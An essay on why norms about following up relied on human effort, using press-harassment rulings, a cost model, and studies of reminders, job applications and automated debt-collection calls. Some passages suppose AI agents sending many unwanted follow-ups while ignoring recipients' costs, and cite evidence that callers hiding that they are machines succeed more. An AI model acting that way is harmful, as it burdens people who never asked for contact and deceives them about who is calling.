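# Automated persistence: why norms about following up depend on human effort, and whether AI agents need contact limits

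## What people accept when someone follows up

Following up means contacting someone again about the same matter after an earlier message went unanswered. A job applicant sends a CV, hears nothing for two weeks, and writes a short note asking whether the employer has decided. Few hiring managers would mind that note, and most would forgive another two weeks later. A note every morning for a month would be harassment, or close to it. No rule sets the limit, but hardly any applicant gets near it, because each note takes time to write and there are other jobs to apply for.

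People put up with a second or third message partly because each one takes effort to send, so most senders soon stop without being told to. An AI system can write thousands of tailored follow-ups with almost no human effort, so effort no longer limits how many are sent, and the norm has no clear limit of its own.

The argument depends on the claim that ordinary norms about contacting people include a limit, and that the effort involved did much to keep senders within it. A few terms help in testing this claim. An *attempt* is one act of trying to reach somebody through any channel, whether or not anyone answers, such as a letter, a knock or a call that rings out. The *recipient* is the person or institution the sender is trying to reach. A *follow-up* is a further attempt on the same matter after an earlier one brought no reply or an unwelcome one. *Persistence* means continuing to make attempts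 after silence, delay or refusal. The term implies no blame and also covers an applicant's polite note after two weeks.

*Silence* is the absence of any reply, so the sender cannot tell whether the recipient missed the message, is busy or does not want contact. A *refusal* is a reply, notice or stated policy from which the sender can tell that the recipient does not want contact or will not engage. A "no cold callers" sign on a gate is therefore a refusal.

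A *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf someone or something else makes the attempts, as a newspaper is for its reporter. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions such as sending messages or placing calls with some autonomy. It is usually built around a language model, which is software that has learned from very large collections of text to produce more of it. Lawyers and economists use "agent" in a different sense, for a human representative such as an estate agent. The recipient has given the agent no instructions.

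### The visitor at the door

People rarely write down norms about approaching others, because they learn them from one another. Occasionally a court has to write one down to settle a dispute, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013). Detectives without a warrant had walked a drug-sniffing dog up to Joelis Jardines's front porch in Florida. The Court had to decide whether this was a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. The answer depended on what a stranger may ordinarily do at someone else's front door.

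Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote for the majority, treated the knocker on a door as an invitation even to peddlers. The visitor may come up the front path, "knock promptly, wait briefly to be received", and must then leave unless the resident asks him to stay. Complying takes no legal training, and Scalia remarked that Girl Scouts and trick-or-treaters generally manage it without incident. The invitation is also limited by purpose. A knock is routine even when it is unwelcome, but most residents would call the police if they saw a visitor going over the front path with a metal detector. Bringing a dog to hunt for evidence fell outside the invitation, so the majority held that the detectives had carried out a search.

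Four of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices dissented, and their dissent is the better evidence that the norm exists, because they disagreed with the majority about the outcome but accepted much the same limits on a visitor. Justice Samuel Alito, who thought the majority was wrong about the dog, wrote that a visitor must keep to the usual path, may not come in the middle of the night without an express invitation, and may stay only long enough to approach, pause to see whether anyone is home, and leave. He quoted a Florida appeal judge's remark that there is "no such thing as squatter's rights on a front porch".

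The resident doesn't have to do anything to end the visit, because the visitor leaves if nobody comes to the door. The terms include no exact limits, and "briefly" isn't defined in minutes. According to the UNC School of Government's *Does the Trespass Theory of the Fourth Amendment Limit the Scope of Knock and Talks?*, the ruling leaves open whether the cutoff for police officers who knock to talk to a suspect is 8 p.m., 9 p.m. or nightfall, whether local custom changes it, and whether a light in the window matters.

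Scalia's terms, however, cover only a single visit. They do not limit how many evenings in a row the same peddler may come back. The question presumably rarely arose, because a peddler on foot had a whole street of other doors to try.

### Silence and refusal

Much of a reporter's work is trying people again, so British newspapers have written down more of the norm about following up. *The Code in full* (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, 2025) sets out the rules that publishers have agreed by contract to follow, with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) as their regulator. Its harassment clause bars journalists from "intimidation, harassment or persistent pursuit" and from continuing to question, telephone, pursue or photograph people "once asked to desist". Editors can claim an exception if they show that the approach served the public interest, for example by exposing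 a crime.

The clause contains two norms that people often treat as one. The first limits how often a sender may contact someone who hasn't answered. "Persistent pursuit" sets that limit loosely, without specifying a number of calls or a period. The second is that a sender ordinarily may not contact someone who has said no.

*The Editors' Codebook* (2026), the Editors' Code of Practice Committee's guide to how IPSO has applied the rules, describes a complaint from a man who as a boy had been a football mascot alongside Wayne Rooney. The Liverpool Echo wanted to find him for a nostalgic story. He saw the paper's public appeal and ignored it, then ignored two calls to his unlisted number. A day later he wrote to demand that the contact stop. The paper replied within twenty minutes, explaining the story and promising to leave him alone if he did not want to take part. IPSO found no harassment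 in the two unanswered calls or in the courteous reply.

IPSO upheld the other complaint, which was against The Sun. A reporter telephoned a victim of sexual assault, who declined to give a story and, by the victim's account, told him "not to bother" calling again. He called again on each of the next two days. The newspaper argued that the calls were cordial, that each lasted less than a minute, and that nobody had asked the reporter to stop. Tobitt (2018) reported in *Sun journalist who contacted sex assault victim three times for story* that IPSO rejected the idea that a refusal needs a particular form of words. It found the third call "unreasonably persistent and unjustified" and the breach serious. The Echo made two calls and The Sun three, so the number of calls explains little of the difference between the rulings. IPSO took into account that the subject was far more sensitive in the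 second case, but The Sun's reporter had also already been refused.

The line between silence and a request to stop is less clear than the definitions suggest. A doctor convicted of sexual assault complained that a photographer had followed him for about 150 yards outside a court while he ran away. IPSO held that he had taken steps to avoid the camera but had not asked the photographer to stop, and it did not uphold his complaint. People who only avoid contact thus get the weaker protection that goes with silence, even when any onlooker could guess what they want. A refusal can also come through someone else. At an inquest into a suicide, the coroner told reporters that the family did not wish to comment, but reporters approached the dead woman's grandmother anyway. IPSO found against the newspaper, though under the separate and stricter clause on grief.

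A request to desist from contact that IPSO passes on to newspapers can lose its force as time passes or circumstances change, according to the Editors' Code of Practice Committee, which says there is "no set formula" for deciding when. In *IPSO says requests for journalists to desist contact 'do not last indefinitely'*, Tobitt (2020) describes a case in which IPSO backed a Daily Record journalist who approached a man three years after he had asked for no further contact. But the regulator at the time found a breach when the Mail on Sunday approached a woman some months after two such requests. A member of staff had failed to check the paper's own record of them. Organisations therefore need to keep a record of refusals and check it before making contact again.

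The clause also protects only individuals. When the retail group Arcadia complained that reporters kept contacting its current and former employees after the company had asked them to stop, IPSO answered that a company cannot suffer the kind of intrusion the rule is meant to prevent. A principal is still bound by the rule when it delegates the work. The People asked an agency to follow up a story, and the agency passed the job to a freelance photographer without telling the paper. Someone called the police during the confrontation that followed, and the regulator held the newspaper fully accountable.

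Making it easier to follow up affects the two norms differently. The rule against contact after a refusal applies however little effort the sender makes, because it depends only on what the recipient said. When the recipient is silent, the sender has to judge when to stop, and the effort of trying again has always been part of that judgement. The norm about silence therefore weakens most when trying again takes no effort. Harassment rules already forbid contact after a refusal, but most people who do not want a message never send a refusal. They ignore the message, as the former mascot did at first, and trust that the sender will give up.

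### Limits that nobody wrote

A vague rule can work well for a long time if something else keeps people from getting close to its limits. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, the legal scholar Surden (2007) gave a general account of how this happens. He starts from fellow legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that law is only one of several things that regulate conduct, alongside markets, social norms and the physical and technical state of the world, which Surden calls structure. All of them work by making some conduct more burdensome. People build some structural constraints, such as fences, on purpose. Others are *latent*, which he defines as "secondary costs arising from the technological state of the world". Nobody designed them, but they make certain conduct too laborious to do on a large scale.

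His example is the paper court file. Court records in the United States are public, and many contain social security numbers or details of people's finances. To find these details, a stranger once had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for the boxes and read through thousands of pages. The law allowed this, but the labour deterred strangers well enough that few people needed to ask whether the law should stop them. When courts put searchable documents on public websites, that protection disappeared, although no legislature had repealed a law.

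Surden compares this loss to the repeal of a law. Following the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, he defines a negative legal right by the duty it places on others to refrain from something. If a practical barrier makes others refrain just as reliably, the people it protects hold something that works like a right, which he calls a "constraint-right". Policymakers tend to overlook such rights because they work. The absence of a law is therefore poor evidence that anyone decided to leave the interest unprotected, since the barrier may have made a decision unnecessary.

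A practical barrier gives strong protection while it lasts, but that protection tends to disappear quickly. Unlike a speed limit, which some drivers break despite the risk of a fine, a practical barrier blocks the conduct in advance. A technology that removes the barrier can therefore let everyone do what almost nobody did before. Surden sees the same pattern in copyright, where the expense of duplicating a book once limited copying, as publishers later tried to do with technical locks on digital files.

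Surden wrote about privacy, with radio tags on consumer goods as his main case, and did not discuss follow-ups, but his central idea applies to them. Writing fifty tailored letters to one employer takes hours. Nobody designed that barrier, and no legislature banned the fiftieth letter, because practically nobody sent it. (Certain telephone calls are an exception and have their own legal limits.) The analogy is weaker in one respect, because Surden's barriers come close to making conduct impossible, while effort never stopped a really determined sender. Effort did keep the number of persistent senders down, so we should expect many more of them when following up takes little effort, rather than a new kind of behaviour.

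The social norm may still survive when following up no longer takes effort. Surden counts norms and structure as separate constraints, and an applicant whose software can send endless notes might still feel that three are plenty. But he argues that even where another constraint remains, people are less protected, because they now depend on a rule that others can break. The norm about silence is an especially weak replacement because it never set a clear stopping point.

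The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made a similar observation about writing in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, published on Schneier on Security in February 2026. They begin with Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine that stopped accepting new submissions in 2023 because so many of them came from AI. They describe it as one of many systems, including letters pages, lawmakers' offices and courts, that "relied on the difficulty of writing and cognition to limit volume". The essay gives no counts, and its examples mostly concern how much arrives in total rather than how often one sender follows up. Still, the difficulty of writing limited both, because someone who finds a letter hard to write will send fewer first letters and fewer follow-ups.

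None of these writers treats the old difficulty as simply a good thing. Surden points out that practical difficulty blocks harmless or useful conduct along with the unwanted kind. Schneier and Sanders note that rich people have always been able to hire someone to polish a cover letter or a letter to a politician, and they think it is an improvement that others can now get such help. They worry instead about fraud, such as a lobbyist who writes many letters and passes them off as the opinions of separate citizens. Help is useful to the job applicant too, because someone who never sent a second note after struggling to phrase it in a foreign language had followed up much less than the employer would have accepted.

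## How the cost of an attempt decides when a sender stops

Effort limits follow-ups because a sender weighs what another attempt costs against what it will probably bring. A short rule captures the comparison. Let p(k) be the chance that attempt number k succeeds when nobody has replied to the earlier ones, V the value of success to the sender, and c the cost of the attempt, which for a human sender is mostly time. The sender makes attempt k as long as

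p(k) × V > c

and stops at the first attempt that fails this test. Looking one step ahead is enough if the chance falls with every attempt, because a sender who finds the fourth message not worth writing will think the same of the fifth. If the chance might rise again, say because the recipient gets back from holiday on Monday, the sender should wait instead of giving up.

In an invented example, a successful contact is worth $50 to the sender. The first message has a 10% chance of success, and each later chance is 0.6 times the one before, so the second has 6% and the third 3.6%. A human sender spends five minutes on each message and values an hour at $18, so the cost per message, c, is $1.50. The first three messages bring in $5, $3 and $1.80 on average, all more than c. The fourth would bring in only $1.08, so the human stops after three. An agent that can write and send a message for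 one cent stops after 13, because the expected return on the next message is less than a cent.

The agent's messages are 150 times cheaper, but it sends only about four times as many to each person, because the chance of success keeps shrinking. If each chance is d times the last, the sender makes every attempt for which

k < 1 + ln(p(1) × V / c) / ln(1/d)

The cost appears inside a logarithm, so with these numbers each tenfold cut in c adds four or five messages. If the cost is zero, the sender never stops, however small the chance of success. The stopping point also depends heavily on how fast that chance declines. If an agent tailors each message to the recipient, and the chance is therefore multiplied by 0.8 after each message instead of 0.6, it sends 28 messages before it stops.

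### What repeat contacts achieve

Survey researchers have tested follow-ups more thoroughly than most, because missing replies can bias their results. Edwards, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, pooled randomised trials of ways to get more replies. The summary in Cochrane's *How can response to postal or web questionnaires be increased?* reports 670 trials of postal questionnaires and 88 of electronic ones, up to December 2021.

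In 24 of the postal trials, with 53,555 people, following up those who had not replied multiplied the odds of a response by 1.33. That would raise a response rate of 40% without follow-up to about 47%. A telephone reminder almost doubled the odds compared with no reminder, but the estimate was uncertain, ranging from hardly any effect to nearly a fourfold increase. More frequent follow-up multiplied the odds by only 1.13. Results varied considerably between the trials of follow-up contact, and Edwards and colleagues found signs of selection bias among them, so the true average may be lower than 1.33. They also found that personalising the messages sent with electronic questionnaires raised the odds of a response by about a quarter. This gives some support to the idea that tailoring helps, but it doesn't show that tailoring stops messages from losing their effect by the tenth.

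Pooled figures like these compare some follow-up with none, so they don't show how p(k) changes from one attempt to the next. *Interventions influencing patient-reported outcomes (PROs) response rates in cancer*, a review of how researchers get patients to complete questionnaires about their health, includes a few results for individual attempts. In one study, a single reminder letter with a fresh copy of the questionnaire raised completion from 57% to 70%. The second attempt therefore succeeded with about 30% of the patients who had not yet responded. That is roughly half the success rate of the first attempt, a decline close to the one in the invented example.

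Another study in the same review, which used repeated telephone reminders, doesn't fit the pattern. In that study, 27.4% of surveys came back after the first mailing, then a further 22% and 20.5%. If these are percentages of everyone approached, as the overall response rate of 71% suggests, the chance of a reply among those still silent rose from 27% to about 30% and then 41%. The change from post to telephone may explain much of the rise. A sender who gave up after one letter would have lost many people who were willing to answer. But these studies cover only a handful of contacts, so we can learn little from them about the effect of a thirteenth.

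### The cost to the recipient

The recipient also spends something on each attempt: a moment to read it, perhaps a decision about whether to answer, perhaps some guilt at not answering. Call this cost r. An attempt is worth making for sender and recipient taken together only while

p(k) × V > c + r

Suppose r is $0.50. At the human's cost, the joint limit is two messages, so the human who sends three sends one too many. At the agent's cost, the joint limit is five. Cheaper attempts therefore make some extra follow-ups worthwhile, and a norm that held agents to the limit for human senders would prevent useful contacts. But the agent sends 13, because it counts only its own cost of one cent and ignores the 50 cents that somebody else bears. Economists call such a cost an *externality*.

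The average results per recipient, allowing for the fact that the sender stops once an attempt succeeds, are as follows.

| | Human, up to 3 messages | Agent, up to 5 | Agent, up to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 18% | 21% | 23% |
| Sender's net gain | $5.10 | $10.58 | $11.26 |
| Recipient's cost | $1.37 | $2.18 | $5.29 |
| Both together | $3.73 | $8.40 | $5.97 |

The agent that sends 13 messages still produces a better total than the human who sends three, because it saves so much labour. But the sender keeps all of that saving, while the recipient's cost almost quadruples. Messages 6 to 13 bring the sender an extra 68 cents and cost the recipient $3.11.

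The example sets the recipient's own benefit at zero, which is often wrong. An employer may be glad to find the applicant. If success is worth B to the recipient, the joint test becomes p(k) × (V + B) > c + r, and more attempts pass it. A benefit of $20 raises the agent's joint limit from five messages to six. To justify the thirteenth, the recipient would have to gain about $2,300. B can also be negative, as when someone buys a thing they didn't want so that the messages will stop, and then even the first few attempts may not be worthwhile. (The calculation also leaves out whatever a costly follow-up once told the recipient about the sender.)

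In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on how agents could change markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to keep going through repeated failures far more cheaply than people can, and so to take on searches and negotiations that nobody would have bothered with. They also expect it to be sensible for each user to have an agent send messages or job applications in bulk, even when the result is worse for everyone. If every applicant does this, employers pay more to screen applications and find it harder to pick the right person.

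Spam is an older case of the same imbalance. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that society lost $100 for each dollar of a spammer's profit, about three times the ratio for car theft. The ratio is much lower for the last eight messages in the invented example, which cost the recipient between four and five dollars for each dollar gained.

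A sender would stop at the joint limit if it had to count r as its own cost, for instance because it paid a charge for each message. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies this idea to agents that share one human overseer. It recommends charging for the attention each question uses, which leads the agents to ask less when the overseer is busy.

### More recipients as well as more messages

The example so far has assumed a single recipient. A human who spends ten hours a week on messages that take five minutes each can send 120 a week. If there are more than 120 people to try, the human has no reason to follow up with anybody until the new names run out, because a first message to someone new is worth $5 on average and a second message to someone who hasn't replied is worth $3. An applicant with other jobs to apply for and a peddler with a whole street of doors are both in this position.

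An agent can both write to 1,000 people and follow up with each of them twelve times. That comes to up to 13,000 messages, though early replies reduce the number somewhat. The campaign costs the sender at most $130, less than the $180 of time the human spends on 120 attempts. It costs the recipients as much as $6,500 in total, compared with $60 for the human's attempts.

A fixed r of 50 cents probably understates the harm, since anyone on one agent's list is likely to be on others, and the fortieth message of the morning takes longer to deal with than the first if the recipient has to search through them all for the one that matters.

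### The risk of being blocked

Even an agent with almost no costs has a reason to hold back, because the recipient may block the sender or still be irritated the next time they deal with each other. If attempt k has a chance b(k) of causing this, and the loss to the sender would be L, the sender's test becomes p(k) × V > c + b(k) × L. In the example, a 1% risk of losing a contact worth $20 adds 20 cents to the cost of each message. The human still sends three messages, while the agent stops at seven instead of 13. The risk of being blocked now provides most of the restraint that effort used to provide, but the agent still sends more than five messages.

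How well this works depends on L, how much the sender has to lose. A charity that hopes to hear from its donors for decades has a lot to lose. Someone selling one thing to a stranger has very little, and a sender who can get a new address whenever the old one is blocked has even less.

In *The hidden costs of nudging*, Damgaard and Gravert (2016) measured both sides of this with DanChurchAid, a large Danish charity. In May 2013 they sent an appeal to 17,391 people who had given before, promising that an anonymous donor would add 10 kroner (about $1.80) for each person who gave within ten days. A randomly chosen half also got a reminder a week later, unless they had already given or unsubscribed.

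In the group that got one e-mail, 30 people gave and 186 unsubscribed. In the group that also got the reminder, 46 gave and 318 unsubscribed. By those counts, donors rose by 53% and unsubscribes by 71%, although the figures in the paper's text are about two-thirds and 76%. The reminder brought 16 more donors and 132 more unsubscribes, or about eight unsubscribes for each extra donor. The rise in unsubscribes is far too large to be chance. The rise in donors is less certain, because it was only marginally significant and was not significant once the researchers controlled for things such as age and past giving.

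Departures may have risen partly because the second e-mail gave people who already wanted to leave another link to click. The donations fit the stopping rule fairly well. They came on the day of an e-mail or the day after, and hardly anyone gave later without a prompt, so some of those who stayed silent had forgotten. The reminder also brought in about half as many donors as the first appeal.

Their second experiment tested whether people unsubscribe because of the e-mails they expect to receive. In July 2015 the charity e-mailed about 43,500 past donors in three groups, whose messages differed by a sentence or so. The first group read that the charity normally wrote once a month. The second read the same, plus a promise of only one e-mail in the next three months. The third read that a donor would pay for a child's meal for each subscriber who gave in response to the next appeal. The promise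 of fewer e-mails cut unsubscribing from 0.49% to 0.30% and had no effect on giving. The promised meal had a weaker effect, which disappeared once the researchers added controls.

The benefit of the promise may not have lasted. When the charity wrote again four weeks later, 90 people in the group with the promise left, compared with 70 in the first group. That difference could be chance, but the totals across both e-mails were nearly equal, at 134 and 141. Perhaps some people who would have left in July left in August instead.

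Damgaard and Gravert also used the departures to estimate r. In their model, donors stay on the list as long as the value of possibly being reminded when they feel like giving outweighs the annoyance of the e-mails in between. From the rate of unsubscribing, they estimate an annoyance cost of 12.95 kroner, or $2.35, per message. That is about three minutes' pay at the average Danish wage. Deleting an e-mail takes seconds, so most of the cost presumably comes from guilt or pressure. If r were $2.35 in the invented example, the agent's joint limit would drop from five messages to two. I wouldn't rely heavily on the figure, though, because the model assumes that all donors have the same annoyance cost and plan a year ahead.

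On these estimates, the average donor lost 1.69 kroner from a regular e-mail, even counting the satisfaction of those who gave, and the charity gained about 1 krone after allowing for lost future gifts. The estimates exclude the money's effect on the people it was meant to help. In the journal version, also titled *The hidden costs of nudging*, Damgaard and Gravert (2018) report that ignoring the hidden costs overstates the benefit to donors tenfold, which seems to imply a small gain rather than a loss. In both versions, counting annoyance removes most of the apparent benefit.

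Even a charity that cared about keeping its donors had little financial reason to stop sending reminders, because they raised more than they lost. Each e-mail raised 1.38 kroner per person and cost between 0.20 and 1.13 kroner in later gifts, depending on how heavily the charity discounted the future. The estimate of those lost gifts was statistically insignificant. In *The Hidden Costs of Reminders*, a Behavioral Scientist article about the first experiment, Gravert put the loss over a donor's lifetime at a third of what the solicitation gained.

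An automated sender can learn to account for this risk. Jeunen and Wheeler (2025), in *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging*, ran a two-month trial with 6.4 million users of a tax-filing service. Marketing staff set the message schedules for half the users. For the other half, a system chose the time, channel and wording for each user and adjusted as it learned how people responded. The system's messages led to 21% fewer unsubscribes. Jeunen and Wheeler work for the company that makes the system, and their explanation is a little muddled, since they attribute the result to the system learning when not to send but also report that it didn't send less. Better timing probably explains most of the result.

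Some senders build in a stopping point. Gravert describes how the language app Duolingo tells users who haven't practised for five days that its reminders "don't seem to be working" and stops sending them for a while.

However, unsubscribing is a poor measure of r. In the Danish reminder group, about 96% of people neither donated nor unsubscribed. Some of them may have been irritated, but a system that learns only from unsubscribes can't detect this. It could learn to send as many messages as people will tolerate without unsubscribing.

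### Cost or choice

Some people would say this arithmetic is irrelevant. They think pursuing someone is wrong because it presses on a decision that belongs to that person, however much effort the sender makes. A few of the Danish donors seem to have felt this way. When the charity asked people who left after the August e-mail for their reasons, more chose a dislike of being asked than too many e-mails, and one comment was "I decide myself, when I want to give". A lower r wouldn't have satisfied these people, but their answers can't show how common the feeling is, because they had all chosen to leave.

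The choice account does best after a refusal. In the stopping rule, a refusal only lowers the chance of success. If that chance falls to one in a thousand and success is worth $50, another message is worth five cents, so the human stops and the agent carries on. Counting r would stop the agent too, but only because success is worth so little. If it were worth $1,000, the next message would be worth a dollar and would pass even the joint test. Yet few people think a large contract entitles a salesman to keep ringing someone who has told him to stop. Effort doesn't excuse him either, since a long handwritten letter to someone who has asked for no contact is more alarming than a form e-mail.

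The choice account is harder to defend when the recipient hasn't replied. If unrequested contact is an intrusion, then so are the first message and the applicant's polite note after two weeks. A defender can answer that each message adds a little pressure and that only a lot of pressure is wrong. But then the number of messages matters, and for human senders, the effort of sending each one largely kept that number down.

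Broadly, I think cost explains why people tolerate follow-ups after silence, and choice explains why a sender must stop after a refusal. This division between the two accounts fits the press rulings well, since the Liverpool Echo's second call met only silence, while The Sun's reporter rang again after a refusal. But it has at least three weaknesses.

There is no sharp line between silence and refusal. p(k) falls partly because each unanswered message makes it more likely that the recipient isn't interested. A sender who calculates that the thirteenth message has a one in 4,600 chance of succeeding has more or less concluded that the answer is no. It would be odd for the sender to use that conclusion to save its own money but ignore it when considering what the recipient wants.

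Refusing also takes effort, so effort still matters on the recipient's side. Saying no to one persistent caller takes little, but if a thousand agents may each write until told to stop, the recipient has to keep saying no to get the peace they should have under the choice account. Even when refusing is simple, some people don't finish. In the second Danish experiment, 222 people clicked the link to unsubscribe and 167 completed the process. Some of the other 55 may have changed their minds, but they had also reached a page that asked them for a reason.

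The last weakness is that explaining why people tolerate follow-ups doesn't show that the tolerance is justified. People may have come to accept follow-ups because they received few of them, but a defender of the choice account can say that a follow-up is still permissible because the recipient tacitly permits it. The door knocker in *Florida v. Jardines* was a permission of that kind. If people gave a similar permission for follow-ups when they could expect two or three, the agent's thirteenth message exceeds it even if the recipient hasn't refused anything. That message is then objectionable on both accounts. The accounts may still differ on the fourth and fifth messages, which pass the joint test at the agent's cost per attempt, because a recipient used to human senders may never have agreed to them.

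## What persistence used to tell the recipient

A second letter about the same job often only repeats that the applicant wants it. An employer may still take her more seriously, because somebody with only a mild interest would probably have spent the time on another application. Economists call this *costly signalling*. The recipient can learn something about the sender from an act that people of one kind find worth the effort or expense and people of another kind don't.

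Economists usually trace the idea to Michael Spence, who in 1973 used it to explain what employers can learn from a degree. In his account, able people find studying easier, so a degree can distinguish them even if the course taught them nothing useful. Follow-ups can work slightly differently, because writing again may take two people the same time even though only one of them wants the answer enough to do it.

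### A serious sender and a casual one

In the earlier invented example, a successful contact is worth $50 to the sender. Call this the serious sender, and compare a casual sender, to whom success is worth only $20. Both spend $1.50 of their time per message and stop when another message would cost more than it will probably bring. Their chances of success fall as before, starting at 10% and then 6%. The casual sender's first message is worth $2 on average and the second only $1.20, so the casual sender writes once. The serious sender writes three times.

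Suppose that one sender in five is serious. After one message, the recipient can be only 20% confident that the sender is serious. After a second, the recipient can be certain, because no casual sender writes twice. But if each message costs one cent, everybody sends a second one, so the recipient's estimate stays at 20%.

| | At $1.50 a message | At one cent a message |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from a casual sender | 1 | 11 |
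| Messages from a serious sender | 3 | 13 |
| Chance that the sender of a second message is serious | 100% | 20% |
| Most messages from four casual senders and one serious one | 7 | 57 |

If both senders pay the same for each message, the serious one still sends roughly ln(50/20) / ln(1/0.6), or 1.8, more messages than the casual one, whatever the price. But with the lower cost, the difference appears at the twelfth message instead of the second. A recipient trying to find the serious sender by waiting would have to deal with up to 57 messages instead of seven. If each takes 50 cents' worth of attention, that comes to $28.50 instead of $3.50.

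Even among human senders, the signal is fragile. If recipients learn that second messages come from serious people, they will answer them more often, and casual senders will then want to send them too. A second message is worth sending for a serious sender if its chance of success is above 3%, and for a casual sender if it is above 7.5%. It therefore separates the two only when the chance lies between those figures, as 6% does. If a second message costs one cent to send, the range is one in 5,000 to one in 2,000, and a recipient who answers that rarely has no use for knowing which senders are serious.

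Real senders vary by degrees, so a second letter never made an employer certain of anything. It shifted the odds.

### Tailoring as proof of time

A person can follow up in ten seconds by resending the first letter with "just checking" on top, so a second message doesn't always prove much. But a sender can't reuse a paragraph about the recipient's latest project in a letter to anyone else. Such a paragraph used to prove that the sender had spent time on this recipient, and it suggested that they had written to few others. A person who can send 120 short messages a week can send only 20 if each needs another 25 minutes of reading.

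An agent can do that reading for every name on a list of 1,000. The outreach firm Belkins argues in *AI is turning B2B outreach into a tragedy of the commons*, a Next Web opinion piece about companies that sell to other companies, that software can now find any prospect's funding round or new executive, and that mentioning such a fact "merely proves that the sender has access to software". As a seller of outreach, Belkins has a commercial interest in telling clients that the easy methods no longer work. In its analysis of more than 7.5 million unsolicited e-mails from 2025, the reply rate fell from 0.50% in the first half of the year to 0.40% in the second. Recipients may have stopped trusting tailored messages, but Belkins concedes that a weaker economy or stricter spam filters could also explain the fall.

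### Job applications before and after language models

Job applications provide better evidence, because researchers can see both what applicants wrote and whom the employer chose. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. The sample covers 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. It is divided into the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

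Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18. Most of the score depended on whether the applicant had engaged with the particular job, for instance by showing an understanding of its goal. The rest covered general qualities such as correct English and relevant experience. Applicants who had pasted in an old proposal got no credit for engagement. Galdin and Silbert measured effort by the time between an applicant's first click on the job and the submission of the application.

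Before ChatGPT, freelancers spent an average of about a minute and a half on a proposal. Though that is short, the same person wrote more tailored proposals when they took longer. Among the freelancers who got the work, those whose proposals scored higher for tailoring were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. Employers acted as if they knew this, since a score one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely the scores spread) helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $25.67.

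By the spring and summer of 2024, the same advantage was worth only $14.85. Freelancer.com had introduced its own AI writing tool, and proposals written with it scored 11.88 on average, compared with 5.16 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among the tool's users, those who spent longer scored lower, so employers could no longer detect effort from the letter. Time spent still predicted a five-star result, but the score no longer did.

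In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used 5.8 million applications on the same website to study the launch of that tool in April 2023. They measured tailoring more simply, by how far the important words in a letter overlapped with those in the job post. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. The link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) weakened by 52%, and the change appeared within a month.

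Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and the link also weakened for letters that applicants wrote without it. Those applicants lost part of the credit for their work. A person who writes a careful second letter probably also loses some credit once recipients expect such letters from software.

Both studies are limited because they concern a first application rather than a follow-up. Galdin and Silbert also treat the proposal as a signal of ability, whereas the invented example is about how much a sender wants the contact. Written applications seem to have shown both. In Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*, an economist describes candidates as signalling their quality and their interest in the job. The $14.85 is also well above zero, so tailoring had lost much, but not all, of its value to employers.

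### When the caller is a machine

Repeated telephone calls are closer to ordinary persistence. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese lender that phones customers who miss a payment. Some customers were called by people and others by software. The software followed a script in an obviously synthetic voice and could answer simple questions.

The lender generally left outstanding debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to the software, but passed larger debts to people by the sixth day after the due date. Borrowers just below and just above 300 yuan are otherwise much alike, so a jump in repayment at that point shows the effect of the caller, a method called *regression discontinuity*. Choi and colleagues measured the money collected as a share of the overdue payment, counting later payments as worth slightly less. The software collected 9 percentage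 points less than people after a month, and still 5 points less after a year.

For larger debts, the lender ran a randomised experiment. Human callers contacted half the borrowers throughout, while the software contacted the other half for four days before people took over. By the fifth day, the software was 12 points behind. The human callers then closed most of the gap, but 0.8 points remained after 30 days and 0.7 points after a year. Borrowers who started with the software were also one to about two points more likely to miss each of their next twelve monthly payments.

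Choi and colleagues doubted that the lasting gap arose because borrowers thought the lender was less serious. Costly signalling would predict that belief, since a call from a person costs the lender wages and so shows that the lender cares about the debt, while an automated call shows very little. But after 355 days of calls from people, borrowers should have known that the lender was serious.

Choi and colleagues put more weight on promises. Among borrowers who answered on the first day, those who spoke to the software were 21 points less likely to promise to pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Perhaps people feel they owe less to a machine, or find it easier to break a promise to one. Some of the gap has simpler causes. Human callers made 29% more calls than the software that day, with shorter waits between them, but the researchers estimate that the waits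 explain only about 1.7 points of the 8.8-point gap.

They also checked whether any weak start does lasting harm. Borrowers who first heard from the lender at a weekend, or from an inexperienced human caller, paid less at first but caught up within days. This suggests that the software itself did some of the lasting harm, but the comparison isn't conclusive because even the inexperienced callers were far more effective than the software.

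The software's persistence may still have brought in money. It kept calling small debtors almost twice a day for a year, long after human callers had eased off, and the gap narrowed from 9 points to 5 during that year. Among borrowers with good credit it shrank to about 2 points, perhaps because they mainly needed reminding. A follow-up can evidently work even if the recipient learns nothing about the sender from it. Reminder letters for questionnaires also work, and hardly anyone takes them as a sign that the sender cares about them personally.

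These callers date from 2021 to 2023. Developers now build debt-collection callers on language models. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn built one for calls in Thai (*Following the Flow the Law Requires*, 2026). The newer systems may be better at extracting promises, but they are not uniformly good at it. *Everyone is unique* (2026) reports success rates below 75% for most models in test negotiations with debtors of varied character.

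A more natural voice could also close the gap because borrowers no longer realise that a machine is calling. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019) in which software sold loan renewals as well as proficient salespeople did. When the software disclosed at the start that it was an AI, its success rate fell by 80%.

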